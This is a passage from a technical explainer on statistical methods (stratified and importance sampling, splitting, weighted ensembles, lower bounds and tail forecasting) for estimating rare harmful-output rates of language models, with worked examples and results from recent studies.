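The table shows how much the guess matters. The evaluator correctly believes that the suspected stratum fails 10% of the time, and divides 3,000 responses between it and the other 99% based on a guess about the failure rate of that remainder. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the remainder's contribution to the overall failure rate if none of its trials fail.

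| Believed failure rate in the remainder | Responses in the suspected stratum | Responses in the remainder | Upper bound on the remainder's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 262 | 2,738 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 698 | 2,302 | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,468 | 1,532 | 0.19% |
| 1 in a million | 2,256 | 744 | 0.40% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 99% |

An evaluator who trusts the remainder more gives it fewer trials, so the test can do less to confirm that trust. In the last row, the evaluator assigns no trials to 99% of the population and so has no evidence about it.

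### Bounding the stratum believed clean

Suppose the evaluator splits the budget evenly, and all 1,500 responses from the remainder are clean. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate there is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,500), or 0.1995%. Because the remainder makes up 99% of the population, it contributes 0.1975%, or about 1 in 506, to the bound on the overall rate. This is nearly twice the true overall rate of 0.1%, even before adding the suspected stratum's contribution. A wide test of 3,000 random responses with no failures would give a bound of 1 in 1,002 for the whole population.

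The even split gives a far more precise estimate than the wide test, with a standard error of 0.008 percentage points rather than 0.058. But the bound on the remainder depends on the number of trials there, and the even split runs about half as many there as the wide test does. Extra trials in the suspected stratum do not tighten that bound.

For a test that is clean in every stratum, a general rule follows from the same arithmetic. The chance of a clean test is at least 5% only if the expected number of failures, the sum of nₕpₕ, is no more than about 3. The worst case consistent with that puts all the failures in the stratum with the fewest trials for its size, which gives

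upper bound ≈ 3 × (largest value of Wₕ/nₕ)

Proportional allocation makes Wₕ/nₕ equal to 1/n in every stratum, which reduces the bound to the rule of three. Any other allocation gives a higher bound when a test finds no failures, even though Neyman allocation is best for minimizing the variance of an estimate.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error without assuming anything about the failure rates. They show that proportional allocation gives the tightest guarantee of this kind, but the guarantee is too loose for rare failures. With 3,000 trials, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, a margin 25 times the failure rate in the running example.

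### When the strata are wrong

An error in a stratum's assumed share of real traffic causes a proportional error in that stratum's contribution to the estimate. If suspected requests make up 2% of real traffic and the evaluator assumes 1%, their contribution will be half what it should be, however many responses the evaluator collects.

Estimating a stratum's share takes fairly little work, because the evaluator only has to sort messages into strata, without generating or judging responses. In a random sample of 10,000 messages, about 100 would belong to a stratum with a 1% share, so the estimated share would have a relative standard error of 10%. With 1,500 responses in the suspected stratum, the uncertainty in the share would raise the relative standard error of the overall estimate from about 8% to 13%.

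A boundary that leaves out some of the faulty situations causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the suspected stratum contains 15 of the 20 faulty situations, and the other five are among the remaining 9,900 situations. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but a quarter of it comes from the remainder. With 1,500 responses in each stratum, the remainder shows no failures 68% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.075%, with a calculated standard error of only 0.007 percentage points, so the evaluator would be confident in a figure that is a quarter too low. A single failure in the remainder adds 0.066 points and raises the estimate to about 0.14%.

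A stratified estimate is still unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many tests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that this holds for any strata and any allocation, as long as every stratum gets at least one trial. But the estimate from a single test can be very wrong. If the evaluator put just one trial in the remainder and it failed, the estimated failure rate would be over 99%.

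Using many strata also requires enough trials in each to estimate its failure rate, and adding up the separate bounds gives a loose overall bound. Suppose an evaluator divides the population into ten equal strata, gets 300 clean responses in each, and calculates a bound for each that is strict enough for all ten to hold at once 95% of the time. The weighted sum of these bounds is 1.75%. Because the allocation is proportional, the evaluator could have ignored the strata and applied the ordinary formula to all 3,000 clean responses, which gives a bound of 0.1%.

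Evaluators can also form strata from a model's own confidence. Choi and colleagues prompted models for the probability that each answer was correct, then grouped the answers by that probability. The models were often badly overconfident. On one test with images, a model's average confidence was nearly 60 percentage points above its accuracy. Overconfidence doesn't bias the estimate, because the evaluator uses confidence only to group the answers and then checks a random sample from each group. The grouping helps as long as failures are more common in some groups than in others.

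If the evaluator also uses those predictions to decide where to sample, poor predictions can greatly increase the error. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tested this with DistilBERT, a small language model used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It misclassified 8% to 11% of reviews. They grouped the reviews into strata by the model's confidence, or by a related measure of its uncertainty, and allocated tests by how much that measure varied within each stratum. With 200 tests, this method found 70 to 79 errors on average, compared with 16 to 23 for simple random sampling, but its estimates of the error rate were the least accurate of the seven methods compared. This is probably because it left few tests for the large strata where the model was confident, so each error found there had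 a large effect on the estimate.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) had earlier tested similar methods on image classifiers. On handwritten digits, allocation by confidence found 38 errors in 200 tests, compared with 15 for simple random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were generally no better. Another method chose strata at random, with a higher chance for those where the model was less confident. Its estimates jumped whenever it sampled a confident wrong answer. An evaluator looking for rare harm should expect such cases, because the most worrying failures may be those where the model is confident and the evaluator doesn't expect a problem.

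### Experiments with language models

Several studies from 2026 measured how much these allocations improve precision. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which the model was right 80.5% of the time. They knew all the correct answers, so they could run 5,000 simulations of an evaluator who checks only 200 of the model's answers.

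Giving each confidence stratum the same number of checks led to a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because most answers were in one or two strata, which equal allocation sampled too thinly. Proportional allocation reduced the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman allocation based on the true variances reduced it only slightly more, to 2.41. Simple random sampling would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying by confidence helped a little with proportional or Neyman allocation, but equal allocation did much worse than not stratifying.

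Liu and colleagues estimate the variances with a smaller, cheaper model. The model answers each question ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers vary in meaning. Questions with ten equivalent answers form one stratum, and the rest form four more. They allocate more labels to strata where the smaller model's answers vary more. They tested the method on four sets of questions, including MMLU-Pro and a graduate-level science test, with models from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families.

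With 70 labels, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, averaging 22.9% fewer. In one case, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 uniformly sampled ones.

Liu and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison on one test, varying the allocation and the number of strata. The figures are averages over budgets of 50 to 800 labels.

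| Design | Mean squared error, as a share of uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Five strata, equal allocation | 90.9% |
| Five strata, proportional allocation | 91.4% |
| Five strata, approximate Neyman allocation | 83.7% |
| Five strata, Neyman allocation with the true variances | 82.8% |
| Two strata, approximate Neyman allocation | 88.5% |
| Eight strata, approximate Neyman allocation | 85.5% |

Even with perfect knowledge of the variances, the reduction was only 17%. When errors are common, σₕ doesn't vary much between strata (it is 0.5 at an error rate of 50% and still 0.3 at 10%), so Neyman allocation can gain little from sampling some strata more heavily. In the approximate version, Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every estimated σₕ to avoid neglecting the easy questions. Since a true σₕ can't exceed 0.5, no stratum gets more than about 1.7 times the sampling density of another, apart from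 rounding.

Morikawa and colleagues instead estimate the variances during the test. Their method starts with a few trials in each stratum. Before each further trial, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a distribution based on the results so far. It then samples the stratum where one more trial would reduce the total variance most. A stratum with few trials has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method keeps sampling it for a while even if its early trials had no failures.

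They tested this on errors by a text classifier in CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They divided the comments into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence, and the error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. With budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels, the method's mean squared error stayed within about 8% of what Neyman allocation would achieve with the true variances. Equal allocation was up to 21% worse than that ideal. A simpler rule that treated the variances estimated from early results as exact was up to 34 times worse, and did worst at the largest budget. If the first few trials in a stratum contain no errors, the estimated variance is zero, and such a rule may never sample that stratum again.

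Nearly all these experiments estimate ordinary accuracy, not rare harm. Even the safest group of comments had an error rate 20 times the failure rate in the running example. Stratified sampling has more room to improve estimates when failures are rare, because σₕ can differ between strata by a factor of 100 or more, but σₕ is also much harder to measure with a pilot.

Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten trials per stratum. They add half a failure and half a success to each stratum's results so that a stratum with no observed failures doesn't get an estimated variance of zero. In the running example, the pilot would find no failures in the remainder, and the corrected failure rate would be 4.5%. It would typically find one failure in the suspected stratum, for a corrected rate of 13.6%. Neyman allocation would then give the suspected stratum less than 2% of the remaining budget, hardly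 more than proportional allocation would. Without the correction, Neyman allocation would give the remainder nothing. For failures this rare, the evaluator's prior reasons for suspecting a stratum are more useful than a small pilot.

Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, studies events this rare, but in share prices. They occur in 0.4% to 1.4% of observations, and the aim is to choose a small set of examples for training a forecasting model. If the training gives the rare events as much total weight as all the other examples, the Neyman rule selects equal numbers of each. At a frequency of 1%, this can be about 25 times as efficient as proportional allocation. However, the method requires knowing which past examples were events, and an evaluator can't put failing responses in a separate stratum before judging them. Angell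 and colleagues, who study rare harmful outputs, use importance sampling instead of allocating trials between strata.

### Combining thin and dense sampling

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by sampling the suspected stratum densely and taking single responses from random situations in the remainder. The table compares ways to divide the 3,000 responses in the running example, assuming single random draws within each stratum. The bounds are for a result in which the number of failures equals its expected value.

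| Responses in the suspected stratum | Responses in the remainder | Standard error (percentage points) | Upper 95% bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stratified | Not stratified | 0.058 | 0.26% |
| 30 (proportional) | 2,970 | 0.055 | 0.26% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.013 | 0.28% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.008 | 0.36% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.005 | 99% |

For the unstratified and proportional designs, the evaluator can apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the total failure count. For the other designs, the evaluator calculates an upper 97.5% bound for each of the two strata, multiplies each bound by the stratum's share and adds the results. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the sum has at most a 5% chance of being too low.

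Putting 500 responses in the suspected stratum is a good compromise here. The standard error falls by more than three-quarters compared with the wide test, while the bound rises only from 0.26% to 0.28%. Moving another 1,000 responses there would make the estimate somewhat more precise but raise the bound to 0.36%.

The evaluator can't calculate this table beforehand because the failure rates are unknown. They can instead decide how large a contribution from the remainder would be acceptable, set aside enough trials to rule out a larger one, and use the rest for the suspected strata. For example, bounding the remainder's contribution below 0.15% at the 97.5% level takes about 2,430 responses from the remainder, all without a failure. Morikawa and colleagues likewise recommend a minimum number of trials in every stratum, because an allocation that only minimises variance can undersample groups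 that matter for safety.

For the running example, the evaluator could take five responses in each of the 100 suspected situations and one response in each of 2,500 random draws from the other 9,900. Covering every suspected situation lowers the standard error a little more, to 0.010 points. A typical result is 50 failures in the suspected stratum and none elsewhere, which gives

estimated failure rate = 0.01 × 50/500 + 0.99 × 0/2,500 = 0.1%

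upper bound = 0.01 × 13.0% + 0.99 × 0.147% = 0.28%

More than half of the bound comes from the stratum where the test found no failures. With 10,000 clean responses there instead of 2,500, the bound would drop to about 0.17%.

If one of the 2,500 responses fails, the evaluator has to count it at its full weight, which raises the estimate to 0.14% and the bound to 0.35%. It would be wrong to move that situation into the suspected stratum afterwards and give it a smaller weight. The evaluator can investigate the failure separately and redraw the boundary for the next test, which should use fresh responses.

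## Sampling where failures are likely and correcting for it

Stratified sampling lets an evaluator test some parts of the population more heavily than others, but every situation within a stratum has the same chance of being drawn. Importance sampling lets that chance vary between individual situations, or even individual responses. The evaluator samples most often where failures seem likely, then weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling.

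### The weighted estimate

Suppose situation x makes up a share P(x) of the population, and the evaluator draws it with probability Q(x). Statisticians call Q the proposal distribution. If the evaluator draws a situation 50 times as often as it really occurs, a failure there should count for only a fiftieth of a failure. Each draw therefore has the weight

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the draws that failed, divided by the number of draws n.

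This estimate is unbiased for almost any choice of Q. Let r(x) be the elicitation probability in situation x. A draw picks x with probability Q(x), the model then fails with probability r(x), and the failure adds P(x)/Q(x) to the total. On average, one draw contributes

sum over x of Q(x) × r(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = sum over x of P(x) × r(x) = p

because Q cancels out. The only condition is that Q(x) must be above zero wherever the model can fail. If the evaluator never draws a situation, no weight can restore its failures.

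The choice of Q does affect the variance. Repeating the calculation with squared weights gives

variance of the estimate = (p × w̄ − p²)/n

where w̄ is the average weight of a failure, taken over the failures that would occur in the population. In ordinary random sampling every weight is 1, and the formula becomes p(1 − p)/n as before. Importance sampling lowers the variance if w̄ is below 1 and raises it if w̄ is above 1. The average includes failures in places the evaluator didn't suspect. These have the largest weights, so a few of them can matter more than all the rest.

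### A good guess and a poor one

In the running example, the evaluator again suspects 100 of the 10,000 situations, and now takes half the draws from them. These situations make up 1% of the population, so each draw from them has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each draw from the remaining 99% has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

If the 100 include all 20 faulty situations, 3,000 draws produce about 150 failures with a total weight of 3, and the estimate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The variance is about 53 times lower than with ordinary random draws, so matching it would take about 158,000 of them.

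If four of the 20 faulty situations are outside the suspected group, a fifth of all failures have a weight of 1.98. This raises w̄ from 0.02 to 0.41 and reduces the gain from 53-fold to about 2.4-fold.

As with a badly drawn stratum, a single test will usually give an estimate that is too low but looks precise. There is a 74% chance that the 3,000 draws include no failures from the other four situations. In that case, the evaluator typically sees 120 failures, all in the suspected group, and estimates the rate at 0.08%. The 95% interval, from 0.066% to 0.094%, excludes the true rate.

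The table shows how the share of draws sent to the suspected situations affects this trade-off. The gain is the variance of the estimate under ordinary random sampling divided by its variance under the design.

| Share of draws in the suspected 1% | Gain if it contains all 20 faulty situations | Gain if it misses four | Chance of no failures from those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary sampling) | 1 | 1 | 55% |
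| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 58% |
| 50% | 53 | 2.4 | 74% |
| 90% | 99 | 0.5 | 94% |

Sending 90% of the draws to the suspected group works best if the guess is right. But if it misses four situations, the variance is twice that of ordinary sampling, and the problem goes undetected in 94% of tests.

A common safeguard is defensive sampling, in which the evaluator takes a fixed share λ of the draws from the ordinary population. Q(x) is then at least λP(x), so no weight exceeds 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of ordinary sampling. This limits the damage from a bad guess about where failures are likely, but the test can still miss failures where the evaluator didn't expect them.

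### Learning where failures lie

Testers can use failures found early in a test to decide where to look for more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated this with the cross-entropy method, which improves a proposal distribution over several rounds of sampling.

The study used nine templates for school mathematics problems, with blanks for names and numbers. One asks how many of a juggler's balls are blue golf balls, given the total and two fractions. Each template has about 100,000 versions, and the population is all of these versions, weighted equally. The model answers each version several times, and the version counts as a failure if the majority vote is wrong.

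The first round draws N versions uniformly. For each blank, the method then calculates how much of the failures' total weight comes from each value:

new share of value j = (total weight of failures with value j)/(total weight of all failures)

It moves the proposal a tenth of the way towards these shares and draws again. If a round produces no failures, the proposal stays the same. After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues mix in 10%, 30% or 50% uniform draws as defensive sampling and estimate the failure rate in the usual way. The learning rounds also need the weights, because without them a value that already had a high probability under the proposal would look more dangerous just from being drawn more often.

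The method adjusts each blank separately. If failures require a particular pair of numbers in two blanks, it starts drawing both numbers more often, but it may also combine each with other numbers that don't cause failures. This wastes some draws but doesn't bias the estimate.

The goal is a proposal that draws each version in proportion to its share of all failures. Kim and colleagues describe this as the lowest-variance choice, which is true only if every version that can fail does so equally often. In general, the variance is lowest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √r(x), for the same reason that Neyman allocation uses standard deviations instead of failure rates. The difference is probably small here, because majority voting pushes most elicitation probabilities towards 0 or 1.

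The failures were highly concentrated. In three combinations of model and template, a single value in a single blank accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. On the juggling template, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The table shows how many times more versions uniform sampling would need for an equally narrow interval. The figures are for 10% defensive sampling and the largest number of votes tested for each model.

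| Model | Votes per version | Templates | Smallest gain | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 16 | 8 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 24 | 5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 16 | 4 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 156 |

The 156-fold gain is an outlier. For the same model and template, the gain was only 2.75-fold with eight votes and 1.06-fold with four. Voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves consistent ones, which are concentrated in fewer versions and therefore easier to target. Gains were smallest where failures were common and spread out. For example, Gemini's gain was 1.0-fold on a template where it failed 2.59% of the time.

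With this precision, Kim and colleagues could tell apart models that all looked nearly perfect. On one template, they estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for the Qwen model.

The published gains are probably higher than an evaluator would achieve in practice. To check their 99% intervals, Kim and colleagues repeated each test 100 times and compared the results with a nearly exact answer computed from stored responses to every version. They reported only designs whose intervals contained that answer in at least 98 repetitions, then took the most efficient of these. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't filter designs this way. The filter is also fairly loose, since a design with a true coverage of 97% would pass it 42% of the time.

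The method also needs some failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. Their learning rounds used at least 500 draws each, so ten rounds took at least 5,000, more than the whole budget in the running example. If the evaluator in that example used ten rounds of 300 draws, the first round would contain no failures 74% of the time. Even after finding a failure, the method could generalise from it only if the faulty situations shared a recognisable feature.

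The results support the running example's assumption that a few situations can cause most failures, at least for arithmetic. Kim and colleagues didn't test harmful behaviour, and they name safety guardrails as an area for future work.

### Rare responses to one prompt

Importance sampling can also apply to responses. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample unusual responses to it more often, which helps when the prompt's elicitation probability is very small.

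Their test with 313 harmful requests, described earlier for two models, showed that such prompts are common. The table adds the other three models and again gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | One response (most likely word at each step) | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
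| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of responses can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few responses per request, but to more of them after about 1,000 responses per request. The last column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would be counted as failures in that column even if the model never failed.

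Collecting 10,000 responses per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues draw the responses from a deliberately less safe version of the same model. Each harmful response then counts with the weight

w = (probability of the response from the original model)/(probability of the response from the less safe version)

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every response would then have the same weight, equal to the elicitation probability, so the estimate would have zero variance. Nobody can build it without already knowing all the harmful responses.

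A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, so a response's weight is a product of many ratios. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely from the less safe version, the response's weight is 1/1.05^200, or about 1 in 17,000. Small differences between the two versions can therefore produce very large differences in weight, and a single heavily weighted response can dominate the estimate. A more extreme version would give more harmful responses, but they would be less like the original model's. Angell and colleagues use a cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the requests to choose a version that balances harmfulness against similarity to the original.

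With 1,000 responses per request from the less safe version, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report the same accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

They also tested two milder problems, sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

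These comparisons can't confirm the smallest estimates. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval of 4.8 to 18 in 10,000, so the reference figures are rough at that level. In the main comparison, Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful responses among the 10,000. But some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. That estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the less safe version produced only harmful responses that Phi-4 would hardly ever write and missed a more likely kind. In the running example, the evaluator who misses four faulty situations makes the same error.

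*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) states that a proposal must produce the event often and cover all the kinds of output that contribute to the event's probability. Training a proposal to repeat the failures already seen can make it produce the event more often but cover fewer of those kinds of output, and this approach sometimes failed in the paper's experiments.

A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar prompts. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings. Better estimates for each prompt don't reduce the variance between prompts. They would hardly help in the running example, where a few ordinary responses are enough to identify a faulty situation and the difficulty is finding the 20 among 10,000. They are most useful when many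 prompts each have a tiny chance of failing.

### Splitting

Splitting methods approach a rare failure in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a common version, adaptive multilevel splitting. It requires a graded score, such as a rating of harmfulness, in place of a simple pass or fail. If the levels L₁, L₂ and so on rise to L_K, and a score of L_K or more counts as a failure, then

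p = Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(score ≥ L_K, given score ≥ L_K₋₁)

The evaluator starts with random samples and uses their scores to set the first level, for example so that the top tenth pass. The evaluator discards the rest, copies the survivors, and randomly changes the copies, keeping only changes that leave them above the level. The evaluator then sets a higher level and repeats these steps until some samples are failures.

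A failure rate of 1 in a million could be estimated in six stages, with a tenth of the samples passing each one. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million trials for the same precision. In practice the saving is smaller, because copies of the samples that pass tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than independent samples.

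Splitting only works if there are intermediate levels between success and failure. The running example has none, because each situation is either faulty or sound and nothing distinguishes a near miss from an ordinary success. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies splitting to behaviour that varies in severity. Its version sets the levels during the test and needs no access to the model's internals.

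Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, copy partial responses while the model is still writing them. The model starts N responses, each with weight 1/N. At set points the method pauses and groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then draws about the same number of copies from each group at random, with heavier responses more likely to be chosen. The copies replace the group and share its total weight equally, and the model continues writing from them. The estimated elicitation probability is the total weight of the finished responses that fail.

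Suppose six of eight partial responses look harmless and two look worrying, and each has a weight of 1/8. Resampling each group to four copies, which share the group's total weight equally, gives each harmless copy a weight of 3/16 and each worrying copy a weight of 1/16. If two of the worrying copies then end in failure and the other six copies don't, the estimated failure rate is 2/16, or 12.5%.

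On average, the copies of a partial response have a total weight equal to the original's, so the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the responses. Poor grouping only increases the variance. Liu and colleagues derive a large-sample variance formula with the same structure as the one for stratified sampling. The variance is lowest when the responses in each group have similar chances of ending in failure.

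Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. They used one opening, which led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000, and each run used 14,336 samples. They compared their method with Angell and colleagues' method and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied to language models. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses a learned function, the twist, to direct sampling towards partial responses that are likely to end in the target behaviour.

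| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

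The last two gains aren't in the paper but follow from the same formula. The best version formed groups from the model's internal signals early in the response and from the judge's score later on. It halved the variance, but the standard deviation was still larger than the quantity being estimated. Its main benefit may be that only 3% of its runs gave an estimate of zero, whereas ordinary sampling with 14,336 responses would do so about 84% of the time.

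Small differences between the average estimates mean little because the reference rate has a relative standard error of 28%, as it comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million samples.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run. In two of the three categories in their main table, the model failed 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, often enough for ordinary sampling to work. In these two, the spread between weighted-ensemble runs was about as large as ordinary sampling would give, or larger. In the third, where the failure rate was 0.25%, the spread was less than half what ordinary sampling would give, though this comes from only five runs. Angell and colleagues' method is meant to produce failures more often than the original model does, but Liu and colleagues' version produced them less often in the first two categories, so the comparison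 may not show that method at its best.

The weighted ensemble's advantage is clearer if the evaluator later broadens the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the two competing methods underestimated the rate by about 60%, because they had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The best weighted-ensemble versions were within about 2% of the reference.

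*Foresight* (2026), which studies random processes in general, shows that twisted methods also stay unbiased with a poor guide, as long as the twist is always positive. An evaluator could read the rare probability from the learned function without any simulation, but that estimate would have no error bar and would be biased if the function was miscalibrated. Four of the weighted-ensemble paper's authors had already combined twists with rising levels in August 2026, in a method called adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

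*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to an existing response and accepts or rejects it. Over time, the responses follow a version of the model's distribution tilted towards high scores. The paper covers the process from choosing a sampling strategy to estimating probabilities and their errors. Its demonstration also uses a TinyStories model, and the search is for stories with unusual values of measures such as a readability index, rather than for harmful behaviour. Successive responses in the chain resemble each other, so an evaluator has to allow for this dependence when calculating the error.

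### A guaranteed lower bound

All these estimates have sampling error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* instead calculates a lower bound on one prompt's elicitation probability. Given the judge's labels, this bound holds with certainty.

The method treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the token probabilities along the way. A search follows branches that are fairly likely and whose internal signals resemble those of harmful responses. When the judge labels a partial response as harmful, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total. The branches don't overlap, so the total never exceeds the true probability of a harmful response. A poor search only makes this lower bound looser.

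The guarantee assumes that once a response is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is automatically true in three of the paper's four experiments, where the judge was a list of forbidden words. But a word list can also flag harmless text. In one experiment, some flagged responses warned the user against the activity before mentioning a listed word. The assumption is less safe for a judge that evaluates the whole response, since a model might begin to comply and then retract what it wrote.

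In each experiment, the search processed only 1,000 tokens. For one prompt to Phi-4, the best lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced only about a dozen responses, none of them flagged, which gave an upper bound of around 26%. The highest lower bound for any prompt was about 1.3 in a million, with an upper bound of 10%. These results prove that the model can produce the flagged output, but they barely narrow down its probability. The upper bound still comes from ordinary sampling and the Clopper–Pearson formula, so this method doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to show that a failure is rare.

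### Access, assumptions and checks

The choice of method depends partly on how much access the evaluator has to the model.

| Method | Access needed | What it relies on | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method over prompts (Kim and colleagues) | Ordinary queries, and the true frequency of each prompt | Failures share features of the prompt, and some appear early | 100 repeated tests against a nearly exact answer |
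| Less safe version of the model (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original | 10,000 ordinary responses per request |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | The ability to continue partial responses; internal signals help | Partial responses show signs of how they will end | Repeated runs and a large ordinary sample |
| Guaranteed lower bound (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds*) | Token probabilities and internal signals | Harmful openings stay harmful | Mathematical proof |

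An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers is limited to methods that choose among prompts. The weighted ensemble can work with only the judge's score, not internal signals, but the service must let the evaluator stop a response and continue it from the same point. In the toxic-story test, the version using only the judge's score was less precise than ordinary sampling.

Developers have the access that Angell and colleagues' method requires, but the researchers tested it only on single responses from models that don't reason before answering. For a conversation, the weight becomes a product over every turn, and the evaluator also has to simulate the user's replies. The weights are likely to vary more as the conversation gets longer.

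Repeating a test shows how much its estimates vary, but can't reveal a kind of failure that every run misses. The usual measures of weight quality can't reveal it either. In the running example, the 120 failures from the suspected group all have a weight of 0.02, so their weights give no sign that other failures are missing. In the toxic-story test, the random version of the weighted ensemble had by far the highest effective sample size, 4,085, but 91% of its runs gave an estimate of zero.

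A separate set of ordinary random draws can catch this error only if the failure rate is high enough for those draws to detect. If importance sampling gives an estimate of 1 in a million for one prompt, 10,000 ordinary responses without a failure are consistent with that estimate, but also with a rate of almost 3 in 10,000, which is almost 300 times as high.

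## Forecasting failures rarer than the sample can show

A test with no failures can still contain information about untested prompts. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts without a failure. For one model, the most dangerous of these prompts would produce a failure once in a billion responses, and for the other, once in 500. Both models have the same failure count, but we can distinguish them by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that prompt is a failure.

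Jones and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method in February 2025. They measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small evaluation, look at how steeply the highest probabilities rise, and extend that trend to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive in use.

### The straight-line fit

The method begins by giving each prompt a score based on its elicitation probability p, using natural logarithms:

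ψ = −log(−log p)

More dangerous prompts have higher scores. A probability of 1 in a million scores −2.63, 1 in 10,000 scores −2.22, and one half scores 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.

The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores. In an evaluation of m prompts, a share of about i/m of the prompts score at least as high as the i-th highest. The evaluator plots the logarithm of this share against the score and fits a straight line by least squares:

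log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the most dangerous prompt among n, the evaluator sets the share to 1/n and solves for the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The paper prints log n − b in this formula, which doesn't follow from its previous line.)

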